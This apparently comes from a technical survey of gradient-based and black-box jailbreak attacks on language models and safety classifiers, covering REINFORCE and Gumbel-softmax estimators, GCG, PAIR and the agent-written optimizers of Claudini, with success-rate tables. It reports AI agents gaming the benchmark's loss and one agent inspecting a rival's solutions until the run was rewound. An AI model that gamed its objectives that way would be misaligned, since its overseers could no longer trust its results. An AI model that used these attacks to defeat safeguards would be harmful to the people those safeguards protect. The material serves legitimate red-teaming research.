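A spam filter of this kind might take a message x, write one sentence of reasoning y, and score x and y together with a head. Backpropagation holds the words of y fixed, as it does for any head that scores the transformer's own writing, so it misses the path from the message through the choice of words to the score. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe such a path as "blocked" by the sampled value, and *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) takes the gradient of any sampling operation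 to be zero.

In a transformer where each position takes in information only from earlier ones, the stored forward passes contain the same hidden states as a single pass over the finished text, so they give the same gradient. An attacker needs a different formula to include the effect on the choice of words.

### The two-term gradient

Let c(x, y) be the head's score and π(y|x) the probability that the model writes y when given x. The attacker wants to lower the expected score:

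J(x) = E[c(x, y)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · c(x, y)

Here x is relaxed, so its one-hot entries can take any value and J has a derivative. The product rule gives:

∂J/∂x = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∂c/∂x + Σ_y c(x, y) · ∂π(y|x)/∂x

Both sums run over every text the model could write, which is far too many to compute. An average over sampled texts can replace the left-hand sum, because each of its terms is already multiplied by the text's probability. The right-hand sum needs one more step. The derivative of log π is ∂π/∂x divided by π, so ∂π/∂x equals π · ∂log π/∂x. This gives:

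∂J/∂x = E[∂c/∂x] + E[c(x, y) · ∂log π(y|x)/∂x]

The direct term, E[∂c/∂x], measures how the score would change if the model kept writing the same texts. The sampling term, E[c · ∂log π/∂x], measures how the score changes because the model becomes more likely to write some texts and less likely to write others. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) derive both terms in *DiCE* and note that researchers often ignore the direct term, since in many problems the score depends only on the sample. Simply backpropagating through a language model omits the sampling term instead.

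Suppose the spam filter can write only two sentences. With probability 0.8 it writes that the message is an advertisement, and the head gives a score of 0.9. With probability 0.2 it writes that the message is a personal note, and the head gives a score of 0.1. The expected score is 0.74. The attacker's message affects the log-odds of the first sentence, which are currently log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. At this point, the probability of the first sentence rises at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per unit of log-odds, so the expected score rises at a rate of 0.16 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.128.

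Suppose a change to the message raises the log-odds at a rate of 1 and lowers the score for either fixed sentence at a rate of 0.05. The sampling term is then 0.128 and the direct term is −0.05, so the total is 0.078. Ordinary backpropagation gives only the direct term, so an attacker who relied on it would make the change expecting the score to fall, and the score would rise.

### Estimating the sampling term from samples

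To estimate the sampling term, the attacker samples a text from the model and multiplies the classifier's score by the gradient of the text's log-probability. This log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which a transformer can compute in one pass over the finished text and which are differentiable with respect to the prompt. Statisticians call ∂log π/∂x the score function, which is unrelated to the classifier's score, and the method is known as the score function estimator or REINFORCE.

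In the toy example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.2 for the advertisement sentence and −0.8 for the personal note. A single sample gives either 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 or 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.08. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.128. This equals the true gradient, so the estimator is unbiased, but one sample in five has the wrong sign. It would take an average over about 66 samples to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true gradient.

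Marks's caveat about unwritten alternatives therefore applies to ordinary backpropagation but not to this estimator. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one text less likely makes the others more likely, and over many samples the estimator accounts for all of them. But a text that the model writes once in a thousand attempts will rarely appear in the samples, even if it would matter a lot.

His caveat about temperature 0 is correct for the sampling term. At temperature 0, a small change to the message almost never changes the most likely word. Schulman and colleagues note that the score function estimator requires probabilities that vary continuously and has no deterministic limit. In the toy example, the gradient is 0.128 at temperature 1, 0.089 at 0.5 and 0.000008 at 0.1. The direct term remains at any temperature, because backpropagation with the text held fixed works however the model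 chose the text.

Pope's missing number matters less than he expected, because the sampling term needs only the value of c, which can be 1 if the model's written verdict is "violence" and 0 otherwise. The attack also works against his proposal to sample several answers and block a text if enough of them report violence. If an attacker lowered the chance that one answer reports violence from 0.7 to 0.2, ten independent answers would all fail to report violence 11 per cent of the time instead of six times in a million.

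A baseline can reduce the noise. The attacker subtracts a constant b from every score, which leaves the average unchanged because the log-probability's derivative averages to zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8). With b = 0.26, both samples give exactly the true gradient:

(0.9 − 0.26) × 0.2 = 0.128

(0.1 − 0.26) × (−0.8) = 0.128

In a real problem, nobody knows the best baseline in advance. Schulman and colleagues recommend the average score, which generally helps. Here the average, 0.74, moves the samples further apart, to 0.032 and 0.512. The unlikely sentence has the larger log-probability derivative, so the best baseline is much closer to that sentence's score.

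### Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax

The alternative is to treat the draw as differentiable, using the straight-through estimator that Athalye and colleagues used against image defences. The generator writes real tokens on the forward pass, and the backward pass treats each drawn token as the smooth vector of probabilities. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this "clearly a biased estimator" but finds that the gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons. The right sign is not guaranteed across the many layers of a classifier built on a transformer.

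We can apply this to the toy example by treating each sentence as one token and letting m be the share of the advertisement sentence in a mixture of the two. If the head's score is sigmoid(4.4m − 2.2), which is 0.9 at m = 1 and 0.1 at m = 0, its slope at either end is about 0.395. The straight-through gradient is then 0.16 × 0.395, or 0.063, whichever sentence the model writes. This estimate has no noise, but it is half the true gradient, so more samples would not improve it. It is too small because the score rises steeply between the two sentences and flattens near each one, which makes the slope at either end smaller than the 0.8 difference between their scores.

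HotFlip's estimate can fail for the same reason. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that the straight-through gradient is, on average, the result of replacing the difference in loss between two tokens with a first-order estimate. A newer estimator, ReinMax, uses the slopes at both tokens and has less bias, but in a test on a small image model its standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. ReinMax would not help in the toy example, where both slopes are the same.

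Gumbel-softmax, the noisy mixture that GBDA used for its input, also changes the forward pass. The generator's output at each position becomes a mixture of tokens, which is fed to the classifier and back to the generator as its next input. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) points out that the resulting gradient is unbiased for this relaxed problem but biased for the original one, in which the generator writes real text.

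| Estimator | What the classifier reads | What the attacker needs from the classifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | real text | its score | noise |
| Straight-through | real text | its gradient | bias |
| Gumbel-softmax | mixtures of tokens | its gradient | bias |

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) compared the score function, straight-through and Gumbel-softmax on small networks that make random choices among ten options. Gumbel-softmax had the lowest loss on two tasks. For predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, the loss was 73.1 with the score function, 61.8 with straight-through and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. For generating whole digits, the losses were 110.6, 110.9 and 101.5, respectively. Noise in the score function estimate grows with the number of random choices, which is a concern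 for text because a reply may have hundreds of tokens, each chosen from tens of thousands.

The score function has a practical advantage in arrangement B because it only needs to send text to the classifier and get a number back. The classifier can therefore use any tokenizer, and the attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights. The other two methods pass gradients or mixtures between the models, so the generator and the classifier must share a vocabulary.

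### From a safety classifier back to the prompt

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* used Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate from a safety classifier, through a generator's reply, to the prompt. The generator and classifier were 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's LaMDA language model. The search adjusted six prompt tokens to lower the classifier's probability that a four-token reply was safe. Both lengths had to be fixed in advance. The researchers then turned the prompt into real tokens, generated 15-token replies, and used a larger classifier to check whether they were safe.

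Here the classifier measured the generator's failures. If it also filtered the generator's output, it would block most of the attack's successes, because those are replies it rates as unsafe. To make the combined system fail, an attacker would need a c that is high only for replies that pass the filter and that another judge considers harmful. The two-term gradient also applies to that c.

The direct term can mislead such a search. In the basic version, the classifier took both the prompt and the reply as input, and the search often found an unsafe-looking prompt that made the classifier misclassify a harmless reply. Of 200 prompts, 71 per cent were distinct and successful according to the classifier used in the search, but only 33 per cent were according to the larger classifier, and only 12 per cent when the larger classifier took just the reply as input.

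A second version removed the direct term by always giving the classifier the word "Hi" in place of the prompt. It succeeded only 24 per cent of the time when the classifier used in the search scored the replies with the prompt included. When the larger classifier scored the replies alone, 57 per cent of prompts succeeded, nearly five times the basic version's rate. On a generator trained to be safer, however, removing the direct term lowered the success rate from 20 per cent to 3 per cent.

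Adding a penalty for improbable prompts to the basic version gave the best result on the original generator, 62 per cent on replies alone. A rival method, which trains a language model to write prompts using only the classifier's score, reached 12 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the gradient-based methods, because the researchers ran 500 to 1,000 trials to tune each of their own methods but tried only 40 combinations of settings for the rival. Two of the researchers also rated the rival's prompts as far more coherent, at 5 out of 5, compared with averages between 1.35 and 2.89 for the gradient-based prompts.

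### A judge's score as the objective

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) used the score function instead, so the target model could write ordinary text of up to 128 tokens. The attack searches for prompts that maximise the expected score from a judge, a language model that answers whether a reply is harmful. The score is computed from the judge's next-token probabilities. If a is the probability of "yes" and b that of the most likely other answer, the score is a/(a + b). For example, a = 0.7 and b = 0.2 give a score of 0.78.

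The judge received the original request without the adversarial tokens, so its score for a fixed reply did not depend on those tokens, and the direct term was zero. This prevents the shortcut seen in the basic version of the Gumbel-softmax attack, though a reply can still fool the judge.

Most gradient-based jailbreaks maximise the probability of a fixed opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. Suppose an attacker wants a rhyming poem from a model trained to write only prose, and picks the opening "Here is a poem". With one prompt, the model starts 60 per cent of its replies this way, but only 5 per cent of those rhyme and no others do, so 3 per cent of all replies rhyme. With another, it starts only 10 per cent of its replies this way, but 40 per cent of all replies rhyme. The first prompt does better on the fixed-opening loss, even though the second has a higher expected score.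 Geisler and colleagues show a real case in which Gemma 1.1 7B gave the desired opening a probability above 60 per cent and then continued harmlessly.

The fixed-opening attack is a special case of the score function estimator. If the attacker always uses the same text instead of sampling, and gives it a score of 1, the sampling term becomes the gradient of that text's log-probability. The estimate is then badly biased because it doesn't account for what the model would actually write.

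Purely random sampling would also be inefficient, because a model that nearly always refuses gives almost no harmful replies to learn from. Geisler and colleagues therefore used up to four texts at each step: a seed (usually the fixed opening with the model's own continuation), one random reply, the reply at temperature 0, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. Only one of the four is drawn at random, and it comes from a narrowed distribution, so their estimator is biased too. They mention that importance sampling could largely correct this, but they didn't use it because the estimator worked without it.

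The baseline for each text is the average score of the others. With two samples from the spam toy, this gives a gradient of zero if the model writes the same sentence twice, and 0.40 if it writes one of each. Mixed pairs occur 32 per cent of the time, so the average is still 0.128. Geisler and colleagues changed the baseline slightly so that there is still a gradient when all replies score alike. The attack then makes all the replies less likely if they are all harmless, and more likely if they are all harmful.

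### Gains and costs

They added this objective to GCG, the token-swap search, and to their own earlier projected gradient descent on token mixtures, leaving most other settings unchanged. The table gives attack success rates on 200 harmful requests. A judge assessed replies generated at temperature 0, so prompts optimised using smooth probabilities also worked when the model always picked the most likely token.

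| Target model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's score | Mixtures, fixed opening | Mixtures, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The GCG attacks used the same judge for the search and the final assessment, so some of the gain may come from replies that this judge misclassifies as harmful. The attacks on mixtures used a different judge for the search. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate was 96 per cent under the search judge and 70 per cent under the final judge for replies of the same length.

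Geisler and colleagues' headline result is an increase in attack success rate from 2 to 50 per cent against a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 50 per cent covers only requests for which an attack on the unprotected model had already succeeded, and the search started from the harmful replies that attack produced. With the ordinary seed and all 200 requests, the success rate rose from 2 to 23 per cent.

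A better fixed opening can close much of the gap. *AdvPrefix*, a 2024 method, chooses openings to suit the target model. With these openings, standard GCG succeeded on 70 per cent of requests against unprotected Llama 3, compared with 73 per cent for the judge's score with the ordinary seed. Combining the two methods raised success to 81 per cent. Adding the judge's score helped much more against the protected model, where it raised success from 14 per cent with the tailored openings alone to 48 per cent.

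The contribution of the gradient through the written text is less clear. When Geisler and colleagues picked GCG's candidate swaps at random but used the new objective to choose among them, the attack still beat standard GCG by a large margin. Random swaps always did worse than gradient-based ones, but the fixed opening's gradient was sufficient as long as they used the new objective to make the final choice. They suspect this is because GCG tests 512 candidates per step, so the final choice can make up for a poor shortlist.

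The choice of texts mattered too. Adding only a random reply, the text closest to what the theory prescribes, to the fixed opening did not improve on standard GCG's 35 per cent success rate against Llama 3. Adding the best harmful reply so far raised the rate to 56 per cent, and adding the temperature-0 reply raised it to 73 per cent. The improvement thus came from the deliberately chosen texts. Geisler and colleagues found that using more random replies had only a minor effect once they accounted for the extra computation.

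Each step also takes longer, because the model writes replies, the judge scores them, and the attack computes the probability of much longer texts. A standard GCG step on Llama 3 took 1.3 seconds. With the judge's score, a step took 2.6 seconds when replies were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Testing the candidate swaps took 8.9 of those 13.2 seconds, and computing the gradient took 0.3. On average, steps took 9.4 times as long for GCG and 33.3 times as long for the attack on mixtures. The new objective still achieved more on Llama 3 in the same running time over most of the range tested, even when standard GCG was allowed 5,000 steps instead of the usual 500.

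### The same objective without the target's gradient

An attacker can also try to maximize the expected score without differentiating the target, which can therefore be a black box. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) has the same goal, a prompt with the highest expected score from a judge, but replaces the search with sampling. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to model plausible pairs of prompts and replies. The attacker supplies the reply, and the diffusion model generates prompts that might lead to it.

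*RL-ATTACK* (2026) keeps the score function estimator but applies it to a separate attacking network, which it trains to replace tokens in a document so that the altered document gets a high reward. The estimator uses the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen replacement tokens with respect to the attacking network's weights. The attack needs the target's outputs only to compute the reward, so the attacker can estimate the gradient even when the target's weights are secret.

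## 2023 to 2026: gradient search against large language models

A gradient attack on a language model can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed one. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to tell which. They attacked chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, and the best text optimizers of the time mostly failed.

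In the first experiment, the attacker could add up to 30 tokens after a user's question and had to make the model write a given toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA, the token-swap search that averages gradients over random tokens, succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 61 per cent on LLaMA, a larger model. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to refuse, it succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. GBDA succeeded 16, 10 and 1 per cent of the time on the same three models. Judged by these figures alone, refusal training appears to be a good defence.

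### Puzzles with known solutions

To test the optimizers themselves, Carlini and colleagues built harmless puzzles with known solutions. They took a snippet of Wikipedia text, put every possible sequence of a few tokens in front of it (or a million random sequences if there were too many), and recorded the token that GPT-2 wrote next. After "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". But if the text in front opens a bracket, as in "The first name [Barack", GPT-2 is likely to write a closing bracket. They used the rarest output as the target. Brute force had already found a text that produced this output, so an attack that found none had failed.

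| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Only about one sequence in a million produced the target in each puzzle, so 100,000 random guesses would solve a puzzle about 10 per cent of the time. GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models to attack, so an optimizer that fails on it is unlikely to do better on a model trained to refuse. The 8 per cent success rate on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. Athalye and colleagues had given a similar warning about image defences.

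The puzzles also did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable, so Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept images as well as text. An image network converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the token embeddings. The gradient can therefore be computed all the way from the model's output back to the pixels. Starting from random noise, projected gradient descent made all four models tested write the chosen toxic phrase every time, within 500 steps.

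One of these systems, Mini GPT-4, contained Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so refusal training that had seemed to withstand text attacks gave no protection against adversarial images. However, as with attacks on embeddings, this success does not guarantee that any text would work. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search over text might make such models misbehave too.

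### Greedy coordinate gradient

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It combines the swap estimate from HotFlip with exact checks of the most promising swaps.

Suppose an experimenter may add 20 tokens after a question about the weather and wants the chatbot's reply to open with "Once upon a". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the words before it, the opening has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. The loss can be computed in one forward pass because the opening is fixed.

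The search starts from arbitrary tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Run backpropagation once to get the gradient for every entry of the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Make 512 copies of the text with one swap each, choosing a random position and then a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute their true losses.
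5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss.

AutoPrompt already tested a shortlist with the real model, but it chose one position in advance and considered swaps only there. GCG compares swaps at all positions. The following toy example, with two positions and two shortlisted tokens for each, shows why this matters:

| Position | New token | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
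| 1 | blue | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| 1 | tea | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | rain | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 2 | seven | −0.6 | −0.1 |

A search that relies only on the estimates picks "blue", which increases the loss. If AutoPrompt is working on position 1, it picks "tea". GCG, with all four swaps in its batch, picks "rain", which has the largest true drop in loss.

The full GCG algorithm tests 512 swaps drawn at random from a shortlist of 20 × 256 = 5,120, so each shortlisted swap has about a 10 per cent chance of being tested. The best copy replaces the current text even if its loss is higher, so the last text of a run is not always the best one. But the random batches make the search less likely to alternate forever between two tokens, as a purely greedy search can.

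A run of 500 steps takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. With a vocabulary of 30,000, testing every possible swap exactly would take more than twice as many forward passes in a single step as the whole run does.

Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a request, that would work on many requests. Like the search for universal triggers, this search combines the gradients from multiple requests. It first limits each gradient to a length of 1 so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. This gave better results than using all the requests from the start.

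### What the first results changed

The original tests used two small open models and two tasks. The attack had to make the model write a preset text word for word in the first task, and comply with a request it would normally refuse in the second. The table gives each method's success rates with a separate search for each text or request.

| Method | Preset text, Vicuna 7B | Preset text, Llama 2 7B | Compliance, Vicuna 7B | Compliance, Llama 2 7B |
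|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

These results confirmed the conjecture for both models, showing that some texts defeated their refusal training and that weaker optimizers missed many of them. The preset texts were the stricter test of the search, because they averaged 16 tokens and every token had to match. On that task, comparing swaps at all positions instead of at just one raised the success rate on Vicuna from 25 to 88 per cent, with the same number of forward passes.

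The choice of target also affected compliance. AutoPrompt, published three years before GCG, did almost as well on Vicuna when it searched for prompts that made the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. A chatbot that begins this way often goes on to comply, so the search has to control only the first few words of the reply.

A suffix optimised on 25 requests at once worked on 84 per cent of new requests to Llama 2, while searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded on 56 per cent. A suffix that has to work on many requests may be less likely to exploit a quirk of a single request.

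Most of GCG's parts already existed, so Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built such an attack before. They suggested that researchers had concentrated on text classifiers, where an attack made of nonsense words proves little because nobody can say what the correct label is. If a chatbot should never produce certain content, any input that produces it counts as a failure, however strange the input looks, so the attacker can use adversarial examples in the broad sense. Some of GCG's suffixes also worked on closed commercial models.

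### One attack, many success rates

GCG became the standard baseline, but its measured success varies widely. On Llama 2 7B, Zou and colleagues reported a compliance rate of 56 per cent, Xu and colleagues 54 per cent and Geisler and colleagues 32 per cent. The studies used different requests, judges and settings, so the figures depend on the test setup as well as the model.

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on 100 requests against five open models and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The success rate was 11 per cent on a DeepSeek model, 40 per cent on Llama 2, 45 per cent on Qwen 2.5, 91 per cent on Vicuna and 94 per cent on Mistral.

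They then repeated the search with the adversarial tokens in front of the request. This raised the success rate on Qwen to 60 per cent but lowered it on Mistral to 71 per cent. Tokens optimised for one position sometimes worked better in the other. On Vicuna, tokens optimised for the front succeeded 83 per cent of the time at the front, and 99 per cent if success in either position counted. Some of that increase comes from having two attempts, but a test that puts the tokens only at the end will still make some models look more robust than they are.

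In 2023, ARCA's success rate on LLaMA also depended on where the adversarial tokens were placed. It was 61 per cent when they came after the question and 2 per cent when they came before it.

More than 30 related methods now exist. Some methods derived from GCG average the gradient over several steps, swap several tokens at once, or use a small model to discard poor candidates before testing the rest on the large one. Xu and colleagues shortlist tokens by the angle between the swap and the direction of steepest descent, then draw from that shortlist at random, favouring swaps with a larger predicted drop in loss.

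### How exact the gradient has to be

In GCG, the gradient only proposes candidates, and the true loss decides between them. It might therefore work with a much rougher gradient. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this by replacing backpropagation with a linear formula:

ĝ = A·h + b

Here h is a hidden state from the middle of the model and ĝ is the predicted gradient. They fitted A and b by regression on hidden states and true gradients collected along GCG runs. The rest of the attack, including the exact check of each candidate, stayed the same. They compared both versions against a suffix of random tokens on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

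| Model and requests | Random suffix | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did as well as the exact one, and its small leads were within the margin of error. Both versions had success rates of at most 5 per cent on a newer model, Qwen3-4B.

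Replacing exact gradients with predicted ones weakened attacks on embeddings, which don't check each step, much more than it weakened GCG. Ten steps of projected gradient descent on the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time with exact gradients and 18.7 per cent with predicted ones. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate from step to step. In GCG, a bad proposal usually wastes only one forward pass, because the exact check rejects it.

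Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline used one random suffix per request, without any search. It only rules out the possibility that arbitrary tokens would have worked just as well, and doesn't measure how much the gradient contributes to GCG. A baseline that proposed random swaps but kept the exact check would be more informative. Geisler and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and random swaps did worse than gradient-based ones, so GCG seems to need some gradient information but can tolerate a good deal of error in it.

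Predicting the gradient made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast, though the saving depends on how many candidates each step tests. With the 512 candidates of the original GCG, the forward and backward pass for the gradient takes less than 1 per cent of the computation, so predicting it would save little. The formula applies to only one model and one kind of target, so an attacker has to refit it for any other.

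### Optimizers written by AI agents

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote the optimizers. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, running in software that let it write code and submit jobs to a computing cluster. It received the code and results of 33 earlier methods, including GCG, GBDA and PEZ. In each round it proposed a new optimizer, tested it and read the results.

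Each method had to choose 15 tokens that would make a model write 10 randomly chosen tokens immediately after them. Because the target was meaningless, an optimizer could not benefit from tricks that work only on refusals, such as aiming for an agreeable first word. Every method was limited to 10^17 arithmetic operations, which is roughly 290,000 forward passes of a model with 7 billion parameters and slightly more than a run of the original GCG.

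For comparison, an automatic tuning program tried 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best earlier methods. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached a lowest loss of 1.41, where 0 would mean that the model was certain to write the target. The agent beat this with its sixth version and reached 0.12 with its 82nd.

That comparison used the five targets on which the tuner and the agent had developed their methods. On new targets and more models, the agent's lead was smaller:

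| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | Best tuned method | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The "best tuned method", a GCG variant with a modified backward pass, had the lowest average loss of the tuned methods. The agent's version lowered that average by 26 per cent. But on Llama 2, the agent's version did worse than GCG with its original settings, even though the agent had used Llama 2 during development. The agent also had one advantage over the tuner, because it worked with three of the five models while the tuner used only Qwen.

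Both approaches overfitted, but the tuner overfitted more. As it tried more settings, the loss on its training targets kept falling while the loss on new targets levelled off. For Qwen, the agent's version 82 had a loss of 0.27 on new targets, compared with 0.12 on training targets, but it kept most of its lead.

Tuning alone changed the ranking of the earlier methods. It lowered GCG's average loss to 3.26, about level with the 3.23 of the best untuned method derived from GCG. Xu and colleagues' method, without its jailbreak-specific loss, was well ahead of GCG before tuning but slightly behind it afterwards, at 3.46. A new attack that beats GCG at its default settings may therefore be ahead because of better settings.

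The choice of task also put some methods at a disadvantage. The judge-based version of GCG ranked near the bottom, but the researchers had replaced its judge with a count of matching tokens. Methods that use no gradient did poorly too (random search had an average loss of 12.33), but some of them were run without their templates and starting texts, which were designed for jailbreaks.

### Old parts, few new ideas

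Version 82 adds a modified backward pass from a GCG variant to a 2024 relaxation method, which optimises mixtures of tokens and gradually makes them sparser. Its results show that relaxation can work, although the earlier continuous methods, GBDA and PEZ, had average losses of about 11 in the same test. The 2024 method is unreliable in its original form. On new targets, its loss was 0.27 on Gemma 2 2B, lower than version 82's, but 8.62 on Qwen.

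The agent depended heavily on its library of earlier work. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Without the library, Claude found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

Most of the agents' versions combined existing methods or changed their settings. Version 82 was one of 46 versions that used the same combination with different settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to continue when the search stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random or going back to the best mixture so far before disturbing it. An agent based on a different language model, Kimi K2.6, reached the same basic algorithm as Claude. *Claudini* attributes the lack of novelty partly to the set-up, because an agent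 had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can examine an attack while it runs.

The agents also looked for ways to lower the loss without improving the search. GPT-5.5 put the 10 target tokens into the starting text, where they fit within the 15 free tokens. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen. The researchers excluded this method from the main comparison because it only helps when the attacker can write the wanted output into the prompt. The result still confirms that near-perfect solutions exist, as brute force had done for the 2023 puzzles, so GCG's loss of 7.62 on the same model was a failure of search.

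In another run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began searching over random seeds and starting each attack from the previous best result. This lowered the training loss but did not help on new cases. The researchers also had to rewind a GPT-5.5 run after it inspected a competing agent's solutions and tried to build on them.

The better optimizers also worked on targets other than random tokens. The researchers applied them, without further development, to a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. In 50 tests, the best ones made the model write a harmless preset word every time, compared with 82 per cent for the best tuned earlier method. In a separate experiment, agents wrote optimizers that got past an open-weight safeguard classifier considerably more often than any earlier method.

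*Claudini* argues that anyone who claims a defence is robust should first test it against attacks developed by such agents. The agents automated part of the design of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 could not be automated. People chose the loss, and the agents wrote and improved the search that lowered it. Against a new defence, an attacker also has to find out which loss to lower and where the gradient is misleading, and the random-target task tested neither skill.

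## 2023 to 2026: white-box gradients compared with black-box prompting

Several kinds of black-box attack don't need a model's weights and require little more than sending it text and reading the replies. Since 2023, these attacks have often matched or beaten gradient search in published tests. But few of these tests give each attack the same task and budget, and most use another language model to judge which attacks succeeded.

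### A second model that rewrites the prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacking language model writes a prompt and sends it to the target model. A third model, the judge, decides whether the target gave a reply it should have refused to give. If the attempt failed, the attacking model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. For example, if a chatbot has instructions to write only prose, the attacking model might ask for a poem, read the refusal, and then ask for the verse inside a birthday card. The attacking model can use the wording of a refusal to decide what to try next, whereas GCG, the token-swap search from 2023, does not use that wording.

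PAIR runs 30 of these conversations for each request, with at most three prompts in each, so it sends at most 90 prompts in total. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG on 100 harmful requests.

| | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Success on Vicuna 13B | 88% | 56% |
| Success on Llama 2 7B | 4% | 2% |
| Queries on Vicuna | 10 per success | about 256,000 per request |
| Running time on Vicuna | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours |
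| Memory | 366 MB | 72 GB |

PAIR also worked on some closed models, with success rates of 73 per cent on Gemini Pro, 51 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 48 per cent on GPT-4. Its success rates on two Claude models were only 3 and 0 per cent.

The table exaggerates PAIR's efficiency advantage over GCG. A GCG query is a single forward pass over a candidate text, while a PAIR query makes the target write a reply of up to 150 tokens and also requires computation by the attacking model and the judge. PAIR's average covers only successful requests, whereas GCG's figure is its full budget. PAIR's memory figure leaves out the language models, which ran on other companies' computers.

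Success rates also depend on the set-up. Earlier tests of GCG on Llama 2 7B gave rates between 32 and 56 per cent, while Chao and colleagues found 2 per cent. They used different requests and chose a judge that rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one.

### The same budget for each attack

Counting computation compares the attacks more fairly than counting queries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations used by GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed prompt templates. They estimated a forward pass at 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, and a backward pass at about twice that. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.4 trillion operations. Their version of GCG tested 128 swaps per step, so one step took about 180 trillion operations before the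 model wrote any reply.

The table shows how many trillion operations each attack used, on average, to reach a 50 per cent success rate. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
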